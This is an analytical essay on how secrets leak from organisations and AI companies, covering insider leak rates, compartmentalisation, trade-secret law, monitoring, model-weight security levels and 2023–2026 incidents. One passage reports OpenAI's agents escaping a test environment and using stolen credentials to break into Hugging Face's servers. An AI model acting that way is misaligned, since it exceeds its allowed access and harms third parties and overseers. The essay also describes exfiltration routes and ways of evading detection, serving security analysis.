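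The technology company Unisys found that it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems and cut the number to fewer than 15, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). Dave Frymier, Unisys's head of information security, called an excess of administrators "a common audit finding". Most of the company's administrators had presumably not needed the access. The list of British officials who saw GDP figures early grew in a similar way.

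The NSA had a strong reason to give fewer people access to its files after Snowden, a system administrator, took some of them in 2013. It reduced the number of system administrators, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). But it failed to reduce the wider group of "privileged" users, the officials and contractors with authority to download top-secret data (ExecutiveGov's *DoD Inspector General* (2017), citing The New York Times).

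Shared repositories and searchable chat raise N without anyone adding names to an access list. An engineer may write a message for a dozen colleagues that hundreds of later recruits can find by searching. She will probably still think that twelve people know the secret. That is nearly the right count for careless talk, because people can't blurt out what they have never read. For theft, N is the number of people who could open the message, because an insider who plans to leave can search for it first. OpenAI's single code repository carried the same risk.

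Google accepted this risk deliberately. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of how companies guard research, quotes two former Google executives who wrote that the company shared "virtually everything" with its staff. Its internal website described almost every upcoming product. Waymo, the self-driving car company that came out of Google, alleged in a lawsuit that the engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 documents a few weeks before he left to start a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade-secret theft.

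### Dividing a secret among ten groups

Suppose a company has 1,000 insiders, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking everything they know. The company can let all of them see everything, or split them into ten groups of 100 that each see a different tenth of the information. Either way, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is 0.999^1000, or 37%, because the same 1,000 people have to stay quiet. But if the company splits them up, each leaker can give away only a tenth of the information.

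In practice, someone has to know what the different groups are doing to combine their work. The last column of the table therefore adds ten managers who know everything and are as discreet as the staff.

| In one year | Everyone knows everything | Ten separate groups | Ten groups and ten managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that something leaks | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| Chance that everything leaks | 63% | Under one in a billion | 1% |
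| Average share of the information lost | 63% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

A few discreet managers therefore add little risk. But if managers leak ten times as often as the staff, the chance that everything leaks rises to almost 10%, and the average share leaked rises to 18%. System administrators can pose the same problem if a company separates its researchers but lets one team maintain all their computers, because that team can also see everything. Snowden, for example, could see far more than his work required.

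The example assumes that leakers give away all they know. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a law professor's article on leaks from the American government, distinguishes wholesale disclosures like Snowden's from leaks about a single matter, which are far more common. If each leaker in the example gave away only one tenth, chosen at random, the average share lost would be 9.5% with or without the groups. Compartments therefore help most against people who copy everything within reach, and less against careless talk, unless people who know less also talk less.

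The parts of a secret may also be worth more together than separately. *Knowledge protection in firms* cites research on multinational companies that give laboratories in countries with weak legal protection only tasks whose results are of little use without the company's other work. An algorithmic insight that someone can explain in two sentences is harder to protect this way.

### Staff who join a rival

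A researcher who moves to a competitor still remembers what she learned in her old job. American trade-secret law generally lets her use the skill and experience she gained there, but not her former employer's trade secrets, even if she memorised them instead of copying them. This distinction is hard to apply to research. She is not allowed to rebuild her old employer's training method from memory, but she cannot forget that a certain approach failed there, and she will probably choose her next experiments accordingly.

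In many American states an employer can delay such a move with a non-compete clause, in which the employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set period. A one-year delay would do a lot to protect an insight that stays useful for a year. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all such clauses in employment contracts. Its courts also refuse to bar someone from a new job on the grounds that she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there. The old employer has to show that she has misused them or threatens to.

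Suppose 200 researchers know a method, 15% of them leave each year, and a third of those who leave join a direct rival. Ten people who know the method then join rivals each year. If each has a 10% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how ordinary hiring could spread research ideas faster than all leaks to the press.

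New recruits who share a former employer's secrets don't always think they are disclosing anything. Hannah (2007) describes newcomers who first decide whether something counts as a trade secret, then weigh their loyalties. Those who feel more bound to the new employer are more likely to share. Those with divided loyalties may share in a way that lets them believe they are being fair to both companies, perhaps by steering colleagues away from a dead end without saying how they know about it.

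Companies can give employees reasons to stay. *Knowledge protection in firms* lists promotions spread over many years, and shares and pensions that employees lose if they leave early. These rewards mostly help retain people who haven't yet received them. A firm that loses secrets when employees leave may not be worse off overall, because it also gains when it hires from its rivals.

### When everything is confidential

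Marking too many documents as confidential can lead staff to take the mark less seriously. The Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart made this argument in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, writing that when everything is classified, nothing is. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents, 50 of which would do real harm if they leaked. If it marks those 50 and 50 others as confidential, half of the marked documents are harmful to leak. If it marks all 1,000, only 5% are. Staff who chat about marked documents will then see no harm follow nineteen times out of twenty, and they can reasonably conclude that the mark means little.

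Pozen quotes an affidavit from the same case by Max Frankel of The New York Times. Frankel swore that officials stamped practically everything in foreign policy as secret, and that a few hundred of them routinely traded such secrets with reporters. They could hardly have explained their policies otherwise. Marking too much as secret can therefore increase p as well as N, because people have to break the rule to do their jobs.

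Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, studied 111 employees of two high-tech organisations. Those who were more familiar with rules restricting access to secrets felt less obliged to protect them, while those who were more familiar with rules for handling secrets they already had felt more obliged. Employees may take access restrictions as a sign of distrust and handling rules as a sign of trust. The study can't show that the rules caused the difference, and it measured how people felt, not whether they leaked.

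Employees tend to see secrecy procedures as confusing, invasive or heavy-handed, according to strategy+business' *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, which summarises *The secret to protecting trade secrets* by Robertson, Hannah and Lautsch (2015). Robertson and colleagues advise managers to present secrecy as part of the company's strategy, as they would safety or good service. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) argue that keeping an organisation's secrets causes stress but can also give people a feeling of status and make their work more meaningful. If so, a company that calls everything secret probably loses that benefit, because people don't feel special for knowing routine information.

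### Leaders who leak

Senior people know more than their staff and often have more to gain from talking. Harvard researchers surveyed current and former senior American officials in the mid-1980s, and 42% said they had leaked information to the press at least once. The researchers thought the true share was higher. Only half of the officials replied, though, and the survey didn't ask whether the information was classified. Journalists and officials also told Pozen and earlier writers that leaking is far more common at the top of government than lower down.

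The US government rarely punishes leaking. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years up to 2013. Even among leaks that agencies had referred to the Justice Department or that officials had otherwise publicly documented, fewer than 0.3% led to an indictment. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to identify and that a trial might reveal more secrets.

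Pozen thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the people in charge benefit from leaks. The White House often gives classified information to reporters anonymously, which is known as planting. By planting stories about the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen, for example, officials could defend the programme to Americans without a formal admission that might have embarrassed the Yemeni government. But planting works only if readers can't be sure that an anonymous story comes from the White House. If prosecutors charged a dozen leakers every year, fewer people would leak without permission, and readers would assume that most of the remaining stories were official. Presidents therefore have a reason to condemn leaks in public but tolerate many of them in practice. Many disclosures fall between plants and leaks, because the official has some authority to talk but no clear approval. Pozen calls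 these "pleaks".

He points out that successive administrations did little to obtain stronger powers against leakers. In 2000, President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made any knowing disclosure of classified information a crime. No administration had relaxed the Justice Department's own limits on forcing journalists to testify, even though those limits make leakers much harder to find. Agencies also rarely used internal discipline, which needs no trial. The Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found no records of using it against suspected media leakers.

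Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that legal, technological and political constraints are easy to underestimate. He has a point about discipline, since an agency can't discipline a leaker it hasn't identified. The Obama administration later brought eight of the dozen prosecutions, under much the same laws as its predecessors had. This suggests that earlier leaders could have done more, but electronic records had also made leakers easier to trace, so the increase doesn't settle the argument.

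Pozen's evidence comes entirely from government, but company executives who brief reporters anonymously have a similar reason not to investigate leaks too hard. Their staff may notice and conclude that the rules apply only to junior people, which would raise p throughout the company.

### Tracing, monitoring and two-person approval

HP Labs, the research arm of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, used tracing to protect one software project. According to *Knowledge protection in firms*, staff put identifying tags in the copies of the source code they gave to project members, so that HP could trace a leaked copy to one of the few it had handed out. This lowers p among people who know about the tags, and staff thought the tags worked. But tags can't trace a conversation, or an idea that someone rewrites in her own words.

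Requiring two people to approve a risky action can reduce the danger much further. If 1 in 1,000 administrators would steal files, and the agency pairs them at random, only about one pair in a million consists of two thieves. But if the second person approves half of all requests without checking, a thief succeeds in half of his attempts. Thieves may also choose their partners, as insider traders do.

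In 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that system administrators would need a second administrator present to access or move key information. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013) reports that he said there were some 15,000 sites to fix. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer after Snowden's disclosures, described the other changes, which included independent audits and monitoring staff for unusual behaviour.

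The NSA was slow to put all of this into practice. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general reported on seven of the 40 measures the agency had planned. The NSA had carried out four of the seven, some only partly. It had introduced two-person control of its data centres and machine rooms, but it did not consistently lock its server racks and had not fully installed software to monitor privileged users. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the programme "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders. An AI company that announces similar controls may also need years to complete them.

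It is harder to find out whether these measures deter people, because a leak that never happens leaves no record. Staff at HP Labs said that the prospect of losing a good job, and perhaps any similar job elsewhere, was a strong deterrent, but this evidence comes from five interviews at one site.

Monitoring can weaken the loyalty a company depends on, especially if it covers everyone. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect AI models, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University, warned in the same article that top engineers would join a start-up if a project made them live in rural North Dakota. Security measures that drive people away increase the number of former insiders working for competitors.

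### What secrecy costs research

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose each person who reads a design has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If 1,000 people read it, someone will almost certainly notice. If 100 read it, the chance is 63%, and if ten read it, less than 10%. The chance of a leak grows with group size in the same way. Groups that don't share their work may also solve the same problem twice or repeat each other's failed experiments. People in a secret project can't easily ask outside experts to settle a technical dispute, so the most senior person's view may win.

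HP Labs kept most of its research open to its own staff. Its director said the exchange of ideas outweighed the risk, even though many people could see quite sensitive information. *Knowledge protection in firms* gives a simple model of this choice, in which a company should restrict information less when colleagues need it to make decisions, when a leak would do little damage, when the company trusts its employees, and when patents or contracts offer some protection. HP Labs roughly followed this pattern. It kept government clients' information on computers that weren't connected to the network, but let basic research circulate freely.

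Staff complained more often that restrictions caused delays than that they made staff less creative, which was the complaint the interviewer had expected. Tagging the source code made the software project take longer. Work with researchers in a developing country slowed down because rules there required encrypted messages, while HP's auditing rules favoured plain text. One engineer said he would tell a colleague something he shouldn't if it would prevent a serious mistake. A company in a race may lose more from such delays than from a leak, because being first is one way to profit from an invention. Competition over AI may be why Apple, long known for secrecy, told researchers at a conference in late 2016 that its AI staff could now publish.

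Some evidence also favours secrecy. In a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, companies said that to protect their inventions they relied most on secrecy and on being first to market, and in most industries they relied least on patents. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, found that oil and gas wells using secret ingredients were more productive on average. This doesn't show that secrecy made the ingredients better, however. A 2016 federal law that strengthened trade-secret protection led companies to use more secret ingredients, and more novel ones, but added little to the productivity gain.

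Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, argue that secrecy can help risky ideas survive. In their model, a researcher at a government agency wants to test an idea that could cause a scandal. If her manager approves the test, he takes most of the blame for it. If she tests the idea in secret, she takes most of that blame, but he takes most of the blame for any later decision to use it. Let λ be the chance that the test convinces the manager, B the expected benefit if it does, k the political cost of the test and c the cost of using the idea. Whoever makes a decision pays its full cost, and the other person pays a fraction x. The manager will approve the test only if

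λ(B − c) ≥ k

but the researcher will do it in secret if

λ(B − xc) > k

Suppose λ is 0.3, B is 10, c is 6, k is 2 and x is a quarter. The manager expects a gain of 1.2 from the test, less than its cost of 2, so he refuses. The researcher expects a gain of 2.55 and goes ahead. They want the same things and the costs are the same in both cases, but they disagree because she bears only a quarter of the cost of using the idea.

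The manager also does better by not asking. If he finds out about the test, he has to stop it and gains nothing. If he doesn't, his expected gain is 0.7, which is 1.2 minus his quarter of the testing cost. The model therefore predicts that secret organisations will reject more ideas after testing them, and will occasionally produce something an open one would never have tried. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with two CIA programmes, the first reconnaissance satellites and the MKULTRA experiments in mind control.

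This benefit comes from hiding research from one's own managers, while AI companies mostly want to hide theirs from competitors. But compartments built to keep research from competitors can also keep it from managers. A manager who is not supposed to know what a team is doing has a good excuse if the work goes wrong, and less reason to find out about it beforehand.

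## Leaks and thefts at AI companies

Only one of the best-known leaks and thefts at AI companies has led to a jury verdict. For most of the others, the evidence consists of statements by a company, a journalist or an accused employee. The two clearest losses of model weights are also among the oldest, and both began when a company gave the file to people it did not employ.

### Weights shared with outsiders

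In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. Anyone could read the paper describing them, but Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already passing the files directly between their own computers, so there was no central copy to delete. Within weeks, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

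The speed of this leak gives a crude estimate of the leak rate, p. If 1,000 people had the weights and the secret's half-life was one week, each had about a 3.6% chance of leaking them in a year. The 1,000 is a guess, and the method has the same bias as Grimes's. Still, the result is close to the rough 3% a year suggested earlier for secrets that people hear from friends. The researchers had about as little to lose as those people did, because they did not work for Meta. Many probably also thought the models should have been public anyway.

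Keeping the first Llama model secret would soon have lost most of its value, because in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it commercially.

A model made by Mistral, a French AI company, leaked through an early customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a file of weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People who tried the model noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model, which the company offered only as an online service. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of its early customers had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. Mistral had put a hidden identifying mark in the copy, which may have helped it trace the leak.

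The customer's employee was an insider, like the licensee's workers in WIPO's example. Mistral had probably never checked this person's background. If a company gives its weights to five customers, and 20 people at each can copy the file, it has added 100 insiders who are not its employees.

### The Google conviction and lawsuits between rivals

The only case a jury has decided is that of the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026. He was an authorised insider who took know-how about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models. According to the indictment of March 2024, he started copying files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. While he was in China,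 a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was at work.

Google did not question him until December 2023, more than a year and a half after the copying started. Pasting text into notes probably helped him avoid software that detects people sending files out of the company. The verdict established that he stole the material, but not how much the Chinese companies learned from it.

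AI companies also accuse each other of theft in civil courts. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued one of its former engineers, claiming that he had copied secrets about its chatbot, Grok, before accepting a job at OpenAI. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other laboratories' trade secrets. These complaints are weaker evidence than a criminal charge because they describe what one competitor suspects of another, and because suing also discourages the remaining staff from leaving for the same rival.

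### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for meetings and for briefings with government officials. Someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that he had worked for the company since July 2025, that he had no authority to take part in meetings in that room, and that the recorder was installed on about 28 September.

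The evidence that he planted the device looks strong, though no court has tested it. Cameras recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A bag left in another room held his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. The complaint also claims that he asked about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, and that he planned to plant more devices. Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) lists some of the things he allegedly asked a chatbot, such as how to make a recorder start when someone speaks and how to encrypt its memory card.

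Prosecutors know much less about who the recordings were for. In October they told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit the engineer, a Saudi national, for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In their filing, they left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). He had also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look up which company officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, NDTV reported. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers deny any foreign involvement and say he had an interview for American citizenship in November.

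By late November, the government's espionage case against the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters had weakened considerably. Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge, who had kept him in jail as a flight risk, released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). In October, the attorney general had described the affair as an attempt by a Saudi national to steal from OpenAI, and the director of national intelligence had linked it to a global race for superintelligence.

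At the November hearing, a prosecutor also said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The recorder spent only about two days behind a television, so some of the meeting recordings may come from other rooms or earlier dates. An engineer can also have trade secrets on a computer for legitimate reasons. The defendant has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

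OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. According to the complaint, meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. A microphone would have picked up executives discussing these subjects even if OpenAI had kept every file on them from him. If the charge is true, he obtained secrets that access lists would not show he knew. Nobody has publicly identified an outsider who heard the recordings.

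### Three dismissed safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after searching for the source of a story about its model designs. The company suspected them of giving information about the designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal. Security staff examined their phones and saw that some of the three had set their messages with that person on the app Signal to disappear. This is weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want that setting, but many people use it for ordinary privacy, and neither side can show what the deleted messages said.

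OpenAI says that an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that nobody lost their job for raising safety concerns. The three published an open letter disputing this. OpenAI answered in a statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It has not said publicly what the information was or which policy they broke, and the three say they never received a written explanation.

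Their replies suggest three different accusations. One says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a hacking incident involving its AI agents. He says talking to METR was his job. A second was working with other companies on ways to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from his material before sharing it.

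The third researcher says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had for recruiting work. By her account, she had asked the IT department to remove the access, then accidentally opened a confidential message on her phone and told the executive soon afterwards. If that is the whole accusation against her, she is not accused of sharing anything outside the company. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, adds that all three deny being the source of the news story.

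The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026) that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while OpenAI's staff did not comment. The staff's silence is weak evidence of who is right, because employees who had just seen three colleagues dismissed over confidentiality would probably keep quiet either way. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the letter says that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

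Even if OpenAI is right about the disclosure, the recipient was apparently a safety researcher and not a competitor, which makes the commercial damage smaller but still adds a person who knows the secret. The boundary between what employees can and can't share is also hard to follow in practice. OpenAI has let METR's researchers into the company for a pilot project, and Anthropic withholds model architectures from METR because it considers that information especially likely to leak. An employee who regularly talks to an outsider under such rules has to decide mid-conversation which parts of her work she can discuss.

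### Intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic

The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023 took details about GPT-4, then its most advanced model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. This rules out the most restricted material. It also means that every employee could read the stolen details, so an intruder who got into any employee's account could have read them too.

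In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, used an Anthropic model to help break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Hacktron says they then gained access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

In early October of that year, a start-up called Cathedral reported that it had broken into the systems of Anthropic, which pays outside researchers who find weaknesses in them. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (2026). Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most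 advanced models, Inc. Russia reported, citing The Washington Post.

The 12 hours don't necessarily show that AI agents are much better hackers than people, because the agents may have had an easier target. Cathedral's own researchers had failed to break in during the previous few days, but according to Anthropic, they had spent those days attacking Anthropic's own software and only then turned to its suppliers' software.

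Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. It said the intruders did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of hiding part of what it had done inside the systems, which would break the rules of the programme. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with normal industry practice.

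Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion looks. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the American government, while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

The public knows about these two intrusions because the people responsible reported them, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done. Anthropic says that its monitoring had detected some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. An anonymous American official concluded that if a company only a few months old could get in, Chinese services probably could too.

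### Years of warnings at OpenAI

A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV, found that some OpenAI staff had worried about the company's security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some of these employees came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They believed outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive technical information.

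Their main complaint was that each employee could see too much, both in the shared code repository described earlier and elsewhere. Much of the company's research documentation was on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code, where a determined person could search for it. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but that protection has largely gone because an AI agent can now read all of it. Leaving old material where colleagues can find it has therefore become riskier, even if no more people have access.

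Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often changed the tools to suit their work, and OpenAI did not always check whether the changes had created vulnerabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information that would help them with their task. Although the break-in was at another company, it renewed concerns about security inside OpenAI.

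The best-known internal warning came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He gave it to some board members after the break-in that year. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He has said that the document was a set of ideas about safety, and that he removed anything sensitive before sending it to outside researchers for comments. One of the researchers dismissed in 2026 gave a very similar account.

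OpenAI told Reuters that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and spends heavily on security. It said it now regularly reviews its internal tools and has restricted access to sensitive work. It also said the shared repository lacks some of its code and the critical details of its models, such as the weights. OpenAI appointed a new head of information security in October 2024. In August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning another internal "security sprint".

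The investigation relies mostly on a few anonymous people, some of whom may have left on bad terms, and several of their complaints concern past practices. But Hacktron's researchers say they reached the shared repository from outside, which supports the central claim. Moving a quarter of a large engineering team to security also suggests that the company didn't think the problem was small. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, explained the delay by writing that AI companies compete so hard that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

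### A rough yearly rate for one company

OpenAI has had enough recent cases to estimate roughly how often insiders are discovered, given its headcount. One of the dismissed researchers guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading AI laboratories, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If a third of them work for OpenAI, it has about 5,000 employees. The table counts the people involved in 2026, with each further row adding less certain cases, and assumes that no one was involved in more than one case.

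| Cases included | People | Yearly rate per million staff |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the leaked strategy memo | 1 | 200 |
| Also the engineer charged over the recorder | 2 | 400 |
| Also the three dismissed researchers | 5 | 1,000 |
| Also the source of the story about model designs | 6 | 1,200 |

The minimum of 200 doesn't depend on any accusation against a named person. The chief revenue officer's memo went to employees and then reached the press, so someone with access almost certainly passed it on. Each of the other rows includes people who deny wrongdoing and whom no court has found guilty.

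Even the higher figures are based on very few events. The three dismissals came out of one investigation, so they are closer to one event than three, and counting the recorder brings the total to two. If such events happen at random, a company could plausibly have two in a year if it averaged anywhere from one every four years to seven a year, or about 50 to 1,400 a year per million staff. So much happened in 2026 that it is also a poor sample of ordinary years.

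Undetected cases, however, would raise the estimate. If OpenAI finds out about one in five of the insiders who disclose something, the minimum rises from 200 to 1,000 per million.

These rates are far above the 10 to 30 per million estimated for press leaks of American classified information, but below the rate for British retail sales figures. They count leaks of any secret and average them over all employees, so they are not estimates of p. If 500 people know how a model is designed and one of them leaks it in a year, the rate among those who know is 2,000 per million.

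Counting a company's entire workforce can make its rate of theft look misleadingly low. Google has about 180,000 employees, so one convicted thief of AI secrets in five years would be about one per million employees a year, close to the rate of known espionage among Americans with clearances. But most of Google's employees never work on AI chips.

### Which secrets have got out

| Kind of secret | Confirmed losses | Reported or disputed losses |
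|---|---|---|
| Model weights | LLaMA in 2023 and an older Mistral model in 2024 | – |
| Algorithmic insights and code | Google's chip and software files; details of GPT-4 | OpenAI's shared code; its newer model designs; xAI's claims about Grok |
| Plans and internal discussions | Amodei's post to staff; OpenAI's strategy memo; Anthropic's sales and personnel records | Recordings of OpenAI's executives |
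| Safety incidents | The 2023 break-in at OpenAI, which the press reported a year later | – |

Plans and internal discussions seem to have leaked most often, as we would expect of information sent in writing to thousands of people. But counting known cases probably exaggerates the difference, because losses to competitors rarely become public. Losses of algorithmic insights have been less visible but more serious. Google's files and details of GPT-4 both reached people the companies never meant to have them, and the engineer who took Google's files did so to benefit a competitor in another country.

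No company appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked through people who had received copies legitimately, and neither was the most capable model of its time. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the incidents of autumn 2026 did not involve their weights.

Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach its weights, while OpenAI said only that it had "no indications" that the engineer had taken any. A company could honestly say this even if its weights had been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A thief who wanted to run the model privately would have no reason to publish it. The public record is therefore good evidence that nobody has posted a leading closed model's weights online, but much weaker evidence that no foreign state has them.

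## Protecting model weights and protecting research ideas

As far as outsiders can tell, research ideas have leaked from AI companies more often than the weights of their best models have. This is partly because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, while a valuable idea may fit in a sentence.

Suppose a company caps the connection out of the servers that hold its model weights at one megabit (a million bits) per second. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a one-terabyte file of weights would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days, to send. A 3,000-character page describing a research idea would take about a fortieth of a second. The idea can also leak without the connection, because someone who has read the page can explain it to a friend in a minute.

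The cap gives the company three months to notice a theft, though it can't make theft impossible. The cap is harder to apply to a popular product. Someone who receives 20 words a second from a chatbot uses about 1,000 bits per second, so a one-megabit connection serves about 1,000 people at once. Serving a million people at once takes about a gigabit per second, and at that speed a terabyte can be copied out in a little over two hours. The company could split its users among 1,000 separately capped groups of servers, but then it would have 1,000 copies of the weights to guard. A thief might also settle for a compressed copy, like the Mistral file that leaked in 2024. At one megabit per second, a file a quarter of the size would take 23 days to copy.

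### RAND's five levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out how much protection a company needs against attackers of different strengths. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They sorted attackers into five levels, mainly by the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation |
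|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less, but start with access) |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
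| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level of protection should probably stop attackers of the same level, though RAND claims only that level five could plausibly stop most attacks.

At level two, the company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them and logs every sensitive use. It still has little defence against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Level three is the first that should stop them. Fewer people have access to the weights, and they work through software that lets them use the model but makes copying it difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. At level four, the company isolates the stored weights and limits how fast data can leave, using hardware so that an intruder who takes over the software can't switch the limit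 off.

Even a strong defence can fail against repeated attempts. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 level-four operations a year. If a company has a 90% chance of stopping each one, and a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but agreed much less about what states can do. Many with a national security background said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

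### Why ideas are harder to guard

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five levels to algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half in writing, and listed 44 routes by which an insight could get out. They took 38 of these from the work on weights and added six:

- former employees
- conversations in which someone draws out information under a pretext
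- people who look over a researcher's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden devices inside it, like the recorder at OpenAI
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing a terabyte, but any of them could capture a sentence.

An insight is harder to guard if it is simple or widely needed, if it exists in many places, such as code, slides and people's memories, or if outsiders can detect it in the product. Anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could see the basic idea, but a small change to the training process may leave no visible sign.

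Valuable insights can be simple. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which is used in today's language models and is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A company therefore can't protect everything important by locking up a few large files.

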